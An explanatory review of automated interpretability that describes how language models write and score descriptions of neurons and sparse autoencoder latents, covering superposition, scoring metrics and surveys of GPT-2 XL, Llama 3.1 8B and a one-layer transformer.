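# How interpretable neurons and sparse dictionary features are: what automated scoring at scale has found

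## How a unit's description is written and scored

In automated interpretability, one language model, the explainer, reads snippets of text that activate a unit inside another model and writes a short description of what the snippets have in common. A scoring step then measures how well the description predicts the unit's activity on text the explainer has not seen. Researchers automated this work because even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of units, too many to read by hand. They now commonly use the scores to compare a network's neurons with the units they extract from it afterwards.

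### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Each layer includes a feed-forward network, or MLP, which computes the values of many hidden units from the residual stream, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and maps the results back to the stream. A neuron is one of these hidden units, and its activation on a token is its value after the nonlinear function.

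Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and the names of fruit. A short description of a polysemantic neuron either leaves something out or becomes vague, so it predicts the neuron's activity badly, however good the explainer is. A unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic, and a page of its strongest examples is enough to show a reader what it does.

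The best-known explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic model, in which the hidden vector is a sum of directions, one for each property, each scaled by how strongly that property is present. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Beyond that number, some directions overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the directions it overlaps with, which is known as interference.

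Interference does little harm if the properties are rare. Suppose that "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" share a single number, and that the first pushes it up and the second pushes it down. Most text has neither property and very little has both, so you can usually tell from the number's sign which one is present. Shi and colleagues show that as two properties sharing one dimension become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

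Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if perpendicular directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, each neuron mixes several properties even though no two directions overlap. Both explanations suggest looking for directions in the activations instead of treating single neurons as the natural unit.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

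A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions of which only a few are active on each token. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for such dictionaries, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

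$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from $h$:

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ is a latent, the dictionary's counterpart of a neuron. The matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the weights $W_E, W_D$ and the offsets $b_E, b_D$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

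The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which drives most of the activations to zero. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Training also holds the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking $h$ and enlarging $W_D$ to compensate.

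This loss does not measure whether latents are interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and offer no insight. Researchers therefore have to test whether a real SAE's latents are interpretable, and they do so mainly with explanation scores. The same is true of transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which read or write several layers, or several models, at once.

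A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. A unit's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. The average firing frequency across a dictionary equals L0 divided by width. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had about 131,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 66, depending on the layer. At an L0 of 50, the average latent in such a dictionary fires on about one token in 2,600. Neurons are active far more often, so to make the comparison fairer, some studies keep only the most strongly active neurons on each token and score these thresholded neurons instead.

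### From snippets to a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the pipeline at OpenAI, and most later work keeps its outline:

1. Run the model under study over a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Pick some snippets on which the unit is active and show them to the explainer, which writes a description.
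3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and have it predict the unit's activity on held-out text.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The details vary a good deal between studies. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), summarise the original version, in which Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text examples and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most. Paulo and colleagues show Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths after each snippet. The resulting description depends on whether the snippets come from a unit's strongest activations or from its whole range.

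The choice of text also determines which units get a description. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens. In the 131,000-latent SAEs, about 15% of latents per layer never fired, while 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the text those SAEs were trained on, only 1% never fired.

The held-out text used to score a description has to include passages that do not activate the unit. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" fits every active case, but it is too broad because it also fits many inactive ones. The description "stop after don't" raises no false alarms, but it is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". A test with only activating passages would not show that the first description is too broad.

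### Four ways to score

An explanation score is any automatically computed measure of how well a written description predicts a unit's activity. Three of the four commonly used tests produce one.

Simulation is the original. The scorer, here acting as a simulator, reads the description and predicts an activation for each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$ over the tokens $t$:

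$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0. Correlation doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so it doesn't matter that real activations rarely run from 0 to 10. Bills and colleagues computed the score on random text and also on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages (the "top-and-random" score), because many neurons are rarely active and a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict.

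In detection, the scorer reads the description and a batch of whole snippets, and marks whether each snippet activates the unit. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of the unit's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The detection score is the share of snippets marked correctly. Because there are equal numbers of both kinds, random guessing would score about 0.5.

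Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. For a unit that responds to the tight end position in American football, marking "tight end" is correct, and marking "about" and "men" is not. Chance is again 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues scored random descriptions, the median was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, but the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.57 or 0.58, so a single unit's score of 0.57 may be due to luck.

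The sort evaluation uses no written description. A model receives activating snippets from two or more units, then has to decide which unit a new activating snippet belongs to. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of units, or 0.5 with two. The test measures whether a unit's examples share something recognisable, whether or not anybody can put it into words.

Detection and fuzzing have spread in large part because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 snippets each with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $18,700 for simulating one token at a time. A cheaper way of running simulation costs $3,600, but it requires token probabilities that commercial providers often withhold.

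### A worked example

In this invented example, an explainer has described a unit as "amounts of ingredients in recipes", and two simulators use that description to predict the unit's activity on a ten-token snippet.

| Token | Add | 2 | cups | flour | , | 1 | teaspoon | salt | and | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator A | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
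| Simulator B | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get an accuracy, treat every token as a yes-or-no item and count any prediction above zero as a yes. Both simulators are right on nine tokens out of ten and miss only "salt", so the accuracy is 0.9. Five tokens are active and five are silent, so a coin flip would get 0.5. (Real detection and fuzzing judge whole snippets, but the arithmetic is the same.)

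Now the correlation. All three rows have a mean of 2. The squared deviations sum to 108 for the true activations and to 76 for either simulator. For simulator A the products of the deviations sum to 25, which gives

$$r = \frac{25}{\sqrt{108 \times 76}} \approx 0.28$$

For simulator B they sum to 85, and $r \approx 0.94$.

The same description of a unit, tested on the same snippet, therefore scores 0.9, 0.28 or 0.94, depending on the simulator and the metric. The unit responds mainly to the measuring word and barely to the number before it. The description doesn't specify this, but simulator B happened to guess it correctly. Accuracy doesn't reflect the difference because it only measures whether a token is active.

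### Why scores do not share a scale

Real units show the same gap between scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues report a latent whose description, about web links that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to recognize whether the marked text is a link, while a simulator has to work out which part of the link activates the latent. Another latent's description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identifies the right tokens but gives too little information about the kind of passage in which they activate the latent.

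Rescaling accuracy so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 would give it the same chance level as a correlation. A bigger problem would remain, because the scores rank units differently. Over 800 descriptions of SAE latents from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. Simulation and fuzzing agree more because latents are so sparse that predicting their activations mostly means finding the few active tokens, which is also the task in fuzzing. At 0.44, many latents that look well described by one score look poorly described by the other.

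Simulation scores also depend partly on the skill of the model used as the simulator. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simulation scores rose on average, although detection and fuzzing scores for the same descriptions had similar distributions under both models. On a subset of 100 latents, the change also raised simulation's rank correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

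Descriptions scored higher on average as the explainer became more capable, according to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's web announcement of its 2023 work. This effect may level off, since Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, though they had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of these choices in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored the same SAE latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units. A value of 1 means that each unit keeps its score whatever the pipeline, and they treat anything under 0.5 as poor. When GPT-4o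 mini replaced Gemini Flash as the explainer, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.57 on Pythia and 0.44 on Apertus. Detection scores were more stable, at 0.75 and 0.85.

Drawing a fresh random ten snippets from each latent's top hundred lowered the value much more, to about zero for simulation on both models and to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on the next.

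Part of this instability probably comes from small tests. Van der Ben and colleagues score detection on ten activating and ten non-activating snippets per latent. With 20 yes-or-no answers and a true accuracy of 0.7, the standard error of a single score is about 0.1, which is large compared with the differences between most units. With the 200 snippets that Paulo and colleagues use, it is about 0.03. The result from Van der Ben and colleagues is therefore a strong reason not to read much into one unit's score from a small test, but a weaker reason to distrust averages over many units.

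Mean scores from different papers are not safe to compare directly. Across four text collections (the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and computer code), van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. If two papers report mean simulation scores 0.1 apart for two kinds of unit, the choice of text alone could account for the gap. Scores with the same name can also come from different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues take the positive snippets for their detection test from the strongest activations only, while Paulo and colleagues sample the whole range. Van der Ben and colleagues also define simulation token by token, but their printed prompt has the simulator give one number per text. A comparison between neurons and latents needs the same explainer, scorer and way of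 drawing snippets for both.

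## Scores for every neuron in a language model

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI described and scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. Most descriptions scored badly, and a small number scored very well. A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a good description or that the neuron doesn't have one, and much of the later work on neurons provides evidence about which is true.

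### The GPT-2 XL survey

Accounts of the set-up differ: Atkinson and Feucht's notes give 50,000 texts and 20 top excerpts, while *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which is based on OpenAI's released code, gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 saw the five with the highest activations. OpenAI may have kept 20 excerpts and shown GPT-4 five. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the survey's data, reports that five was the most effective number, because showing GPT-4 more excerpts hardly raised the scores and including weaker activations lowered them.

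Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on random text alone and on a top-and-random mixture. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the mixture as five excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. One reason for using the mixture was that neurons are rarely active in random text. Atkinson and Feucht add that the researchers also wanted to know whether the method would work if polysemanticity were out of the way. Scores were quite low on random text alone and somewhat more encouraging on the mixture.

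The mean score over all neurons was 0.151, and in most layers the most common score was close to 0, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a later survey of a newer model. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI's researchers found most of these high-scoring neurons uninteresting, and they found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

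A simplified calculation gives an idea of how low 0.15 is. Suppose a neuron is silent in the five random excerpts and active in the five strong ones, where its activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the tokens. Suppose also that the description is only good enough for the simulator to recognise which excerpts are the strong ones. The simulator then predicts the same value for every token in those excerpts and zero elsewhere, and its correlation with the true activations is

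$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\sigma^2/\mu^2}}$$

If the neuron fires equally strongly on three of the 64 tokens in each strong excerpt, $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ is about 20 and $r$ is about 0.155. A simulator could therefore reach the average GPT-2 XL score by recognising the right kind of passage, without identifying which words the neuron responds to.

The same shortcut works much better on a unit that stays active through whole passages. With $\sigma$ at half of $\mu$, the formula gives 0.82. A 2023 post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, illustrates this with the residual stream's basis directions, the individual coordinates of its vector. For many of them, the correlation was high when the researchers pooled top and random fragments but nearly zero within a single fragment. A high top-and-random score is thus weaker evidence for a unit that is active on most tokens of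 a passage than for one that fires on a few.

A correlation also leaves open whether the neuron's described behaviour makes any difference to the model. Bills and colleagues had a more direct measure for this, ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions of the next token moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

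$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_{\text{sim}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

$m(x)$ stands for the model's ordinary predictions on text $x$, $m_{\text{sim}}(x)$ for its predictions when the neuron takes the simulated values, and $m_{\text{mean}}(x)$ for its predictions when the neuron stays at its average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that using the simulated values leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that the simulated values are no better than the neuron's average. This test takes too much compute to run on every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

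In August 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the nonlinear function in their MLPs, so the recorded activations were slightly wrong. According to the project's notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the median error was 0.009 in GPT-2 small, and 1% of activations were off by more than 0.084. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly with both versions. Errors of this size should matter most for weakly active tokens, which contribute little to a correlation.

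### What OpenAI tried in order to raise the scores

The 2023 study included several experiments that changed one part of the procedure, and these give the first evidence on why scores were low.

Contractors also wrote descriptions for comparison. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the human ones, but the human ones also scored low. GPT-4 often gave a general category when a narrower one would have fitted the data. If people also struggle to write descriptions that predict a neuron's activity, a more skilful explainer can close only part of the gap between these scores and a perfect one.

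The token-lookup baseline uses no description and ignores context, predicting a neuron's activation on each token from its average activation on that token. In a variant, GPT-4 wrote a description from the tokens with the highest averages. Comparison with the baseline separates neurons that respond to particular words from neurons that depend on the surrounding text. An OpenAI researcher used it to find neurons with less trivial behaviour, including some that respond to similes.

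Bills and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own descriptions and revise the descriptions based on how the neurons responded, which raised scores. Scores improved slowly as explainers got stronger, according to Atkinson and Feucht, and larger simulators did better but did not reach human performance.

Two further experiments changed the units being described. In one, the researchers trained models with a sparser activation function, so that each neuron fired less often, and explanation scores improved. The explainer was no better than before, which suggests that the neurons had become easier to explain.

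The other experiment went further and dropped neurons altogether. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in a layer's activations that GPT-4 could describe well, in a loop that began from a random direction:

1. GPT-4 describes the direction from the excerpts that activate it, and simulates its activations $s_t$ from that description.
2. The simulated values stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the direction $v$ to increase the correlation between $v \cdot x_t$ and $s_t$, where $x_t$ is the layer's activation vector on token $t$.
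3. The new direction goes back to step 1.

With $s_t$ fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of $v$, so ordinary gradient methods can increase it. On layer 10 the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, which is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. The layer's neurons averaged 0.147.

The search for well-described directions gives the clearest sign in the 2023 study that GPT-4 could write and use good descriptions when the unit suited them. However, the search optimised the same score that the researchers then reported. Each round amounts to fitting a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations trained to read off some property) to whatever GPT-4 has just described. Finding a direction that tracks "words about cooking" is much easier than showing that the model uses that direction. The result therefore shows that GPT-2 XL's activations contain well-described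 directions that aren't neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses those directions as units.

### Retesting the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of the descriptions for the survey's successes, the neurons that scored above 0.8. They drew 300 of these neurons at random and took each description to mean that the neuron fires on all strings that fit it and on no others.

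To test whether a neuron fires on all text that fits its description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the bad and ambiguous ones. To test whether the neuron fires on no other text, they searched a large corpus for text on which it fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

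On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that matched its description (the precision), and 50% of the strings on which it fired matched the description (the recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the descriptions contained some information. But a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" and not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not 2003.

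Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original explanation score, so neurons with higher scores did not tend to be better described. All 300 had explanation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a strong correlation unlikely.

Huang and colleagues explain how a description can be half wrong and get a perfect score. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The error appears only if "2001" turns up in the test text. None of the top excerpts will reveal it unless they happen to mention that year, and if a fraction $q$ of ordinary excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

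$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test misses the mistake about 99.5% of the time. Random text contains few near misses, so testing on it rarely lowers the score of a description that is slightly too broad.

Huang and colleagues use a stricter standard than OpenAI, though. They count any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 covers most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Recall is probably low partly because the descriptions don't cover weak activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, because it means neurons don't respond to things their descriptions name.

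The second half of the retest examined whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest inside the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, then replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps for a few common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that cover about 80,000 of the descriptions, or 27%. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by description score, swapped the values of a growing share of them, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

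Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks, with the exception of numerical expressions, where they did better. Choosing neurons that fire strongly on the concept's tokens and weakly on other tokens in the test inputs worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of seeing the test inputs, but its success shows that neurons carrying these concepts exist and that GPT-4's descriptions did not find them.

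The retest is also evidence against treating single neurons as the units of analysis. Even with the successful ranking, hundreds of neurons had to be swapped to change the output, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping just one was enough.

Vague wording causes some of the trouble. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that covers Italian food, pizza toppings or both, so a reader cannot say exactly which text would prove the description wrong. The score therefore depends partly on how the simulator interprets the description.

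### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

OpenAI released a second set of descriptions in July 2023, for GPT-2 small, but used a slightly different method, so the results are not directly comparable. The more informative follow-up came in October 2024, when Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability organisation, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each.

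Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values because each one multiplies two different readings of the residual stream. Choi and colleagues described each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately. The two sides are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates strongly in one direction on text about the Pacific Northwest and in the other on phrases such as "eastern" and "east coast".

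The researchers changed OpenAI's procedure in several ways. They marked the active tokens inside the text, where OpenAI had listed every token with its activation, and they trained a small model to act as the simulator. Most importantly, they had the explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned for the task, write 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and kept the one with the best simulation score on held-out text. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

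One neuron in the last layer shows how much it can matter to choose the best of several candidate descriptions. Four of its five candidates used vague wording, such as "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which said the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. An explainer with one attempt would probably have failed to describe this neuron well. The mean best score rises with the number of candidates along a power law, with most of the improvement in the first few.

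The scores were much higher than in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL survey. In most layers the most common score was near or above 0.5, compared with near 0 in OpenAI's survey. Choi and colleagues also compared the automated descriptions with a human expert's for 100 random neurons. The expert, one of the researchers, could revise a description after checking its score, and wrote about three versions per neuron. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55.

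Those figures depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on descriptions from an automated explainer much like the one under test, so they scored the same descriptions again with Llama 3.1 70B, using OpenAI's prompting method and no fine-tuning. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. Changing the simulator moved the mean by more than 0.2, compared with about 0.05 for switching between human and automated explainers.

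Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator might learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and so reward descriptions that people find less clear. But replacing the prompted simulator with the fine-tuned one raised scores by 0.21 for human descriptions and 0.23 for automated ones, so links that only the two models share cannot explain most of the rise. The prompted simulator was more likely just bad at the task. This check is slightly weaker because the expert could tune the human descriptions to the simulator's score.

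### How much of the low score comes from the neurons

The scores of 0.151 on GPT-2 XL and 0.38 or 0.61 on Llama 3.1 8B come from different subject models, texts, explainers and tests. The Llama test used 20 strong excerpts for every five random ones, while OpenAI's used five of each. In the simplified calculation for GPT-2 XL, that change lowers the score for recognising the kind of passage from 0.155 to about 0.10, so the mixture is unlikely to have raised the Llama scores in that way. When Choi and colleagues tried OpenAI's prompt format on Llama's neurons, scores fell but stayed above 0.151, so the prompt does not explain the whole gap.

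The study by Lee and colleagues is more useful here because it covers only GPT-2 XL. They wrote four new prompts for the explainer and tested them on random neurons and on neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. GPT-3.5 was the simulator throughout. The simplest new prompt, called Summary, shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens.

| Explainer | Prompt | Random neurons | Neurons above 0.35 in OpenAI's survey |
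|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 |

The better prompt raised GPT-3.5's score on random neurons by about 30%, bringing it level with GPT-4's, but made no significant difference to GPT-4's score. This suggests that about 0.12 is the highest score possible on random neurons in GPT-2 XL with this simulator and one short description based on a few top excerpts. Better prompts and stronger explainers seem to help up to a point, which GPT-4 had already reached in 2023.

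The same study shows that people can rate a description highly even when it predicts activations poorly. Five of its authors rated descriptions of neurons scoring above 0.35 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, although descriptions of such neurons had a mean simulation score of 0.23. The raters compared the descriptions with activations displayed in OpenAI's online viewer, and it is easier to agree that a description fits displayed examples than to predict activations from it.

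These results suggest that the quality of the explainer accounts for a modest part of the early low scores. Human experts do not score much better than good models, and on Llama they scored slightly worse. The simulator accounts for more, since replacing it on Llama's neurons raised the scores of the same descriptions by 0.23. OpenAI's direction search is the strongest evidence that the neurons themselves were responsible. The same models that averaged 0.147 on a layer's neurons reached 0.718 on other directions in that layer. The search optimised the score, but even after a generous discount for that, it is hard to see how a weak explainer or simulator could produce the gap. Running Transluce's procedure on GPT-2 XL would separate the causes more clearly.

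Low scores may also result from using a single short description. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method in which several language-model agents split a neuron's activity into separate meanings, describe each one, and revise the descriptions against the recorded activations. On three open models, this gave higher activation correlations than descriptions written in a single pass. A neuron that responds to legal citations and to fruit may be quite predictable once its description mentions both. It is still polysemantic, though, and a longer description makes it harder to say what its activity means on a given token.

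### What a complete survey can establish

A small sample of neurons is enough to estimate the average score. Lee and colleagues estimated the mean for random neurons with a standard error of about 0.005 from ten neurons per layer. A complete survey is useful for studying the rare neurons with high scores. If between 0.3% and 0.6% of neurons score above 0.8, a random sample of 1,000 would contain three to six of them, too few to show what they have in common or where in the network they are. Lee and colleagues found the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons mostly in the early layers. A complete survey also provides a searchable index. Transluce built a tool on its descriptions that lets users look up the neurons behind a particular output and change their activity.

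The top-scoring neurons in a survey this large will look better than they are. Some of the 307,200 neurons scored high partly because their ten test excerpts happened to suit the description. Lee and colleagues' results, from a weaker simulator, are consistent with this. With OpenAI's prompt, random neurons averaged 0.121, about a fifth below the original mean of 0.151. Neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 averaged 0.228, more than a third below their original average. Part of the extra drop may come from Lee and colleagues not repeating the steps OpenAI used to refine its published descriptions, but selecting neurons by a noisy score would produce the same pattern. Anyone who takes the top thousand neurons from such a survey should score them again on fresh text before relying on them.

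Scoring every neuron cannot show whether another kind of unit would score higher. A mean of 0.15 or 0.6 does not by itself show how interpretable neurons are, because changing only the simulator can shift it by 0.2. It has to be compared with the score of a different kind of unit from the same model. The direction search made this comparison in a single layer, using directions that the researchers had tuned to score well. Sparse dictionaries allow a fairer comparison because their training does not use the explanation score.

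## Neurons and dictionary latents scored side by side

In the simplest comparison, researchers sample neurons and latents at random from one model, have the same explainer describe them all, and score the descriptions in the same way. Four research teams published comparisons of roughly this kind between September 2023 and October 2024, on models ranging from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents scored higher in all four, but one team mainly compared them with directions that aren't neurons and found almost no difference in the last layer.

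### A transformer small enough to check by hand

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors and did most of their analysis on an SAE with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. The SAE's only input is the 512 neuron activations, so its latents are another way of describing the same activations. This makes the comparison between neurons and latents more direct than most later ones, which take the two from different places in the model.

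Before scoring, they dropped 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired in fewer than one in a million. They found almost nothing interpretable in the second group. Leaving out these 460 latents, 11% of the dictionary, makes it look slightly more interpretable than it is. If all of them had counted as failures, the median would have been the score at roughly the 44th percentile of the remaining latents.

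The researchers trusted human judgment more than any automatic measure, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of units without knowing which were neurons. For each unit he formed an interpretation and gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next fit it (0 to 3)
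- how specific it is (0 to 3)

He could add a point if the next-token effects that didn't fit were clearly weaker than those that did. He could add it only when the fit was imperfect, so the maximum score is 14.

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to a reader who sees only their strongest examples. Jermyn therefore took 412 slices from across the whole range of activation strengths of 162 units, and rated each slice against the unit's overall interpretation. The median slice from a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about what it responds to.

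The sample was small, and the only rater was also an author. The blinding may have been imperfect too, since neurons fire on far more text than latents do and their examples probably look different. These weaknesses don't seem enough to explain a 12-point gap on a 14-point scale. But a score of 0 only means that the rater found no single interpretation for a neuron. A neuron that responds to three clear but unrelated things could also score very low.

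For the automated comparison, Claude 2 wrote a description of each unit after seeing 49 short examples. Most came from across the unit's activation range, five were random, and ten contained the unit's strongest tokens in other contexts. Those ten help Claude notice, for example, that a latent responds to "the" only in writing about machine learning. Claude also saw which tokens the unit makes more and less likely to come next. In a new session, Claude used only the description to predict the unit's activation on each token in 60 new nine-token examples, or 540 predictions per unit. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activations, set to 0 for any unit where Claude predicted the same value for every token.

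Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and the score distributions were almost the same with the Pearson correlation that Bills and colleagues used. For 19% of neurons and 13% of latents, Claude failed to mark off its description, so the simulator received its whole chain of reasoning, which may have revealed specific words. But long descriptions didn't score significantly differently from short ones.

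One variation changed the results considerably. Half of the 60 test examples come from chosen levels of a unit's activation, and 20 more contain its strongest tokens in other contexts, so the test text is very unlike ordinary text. To correct for this, Bricken and colleagues tried weighting the tokens. A token from a random example counts as 1, and a token from an activation interval counts as

$$w = f \cdot p$$

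where $f$ is the unit's firing frequency and $p$ is the share of its active tokens that fall in that interval. With these weights, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

For a latent that fires on one token in 10,000, the 450 tokens from the chosen examples have a weight of at most 0.0001 each, or 0.045 in total. The 90 tokens from random examples have a total weight of 90. The score therefore depends almost entirely on those 90 tokens, where the latent rarely fires, and one false positive can ruin it. Neurons gave the simulator more to predict, since on average 54% of their activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 88% for the latents.

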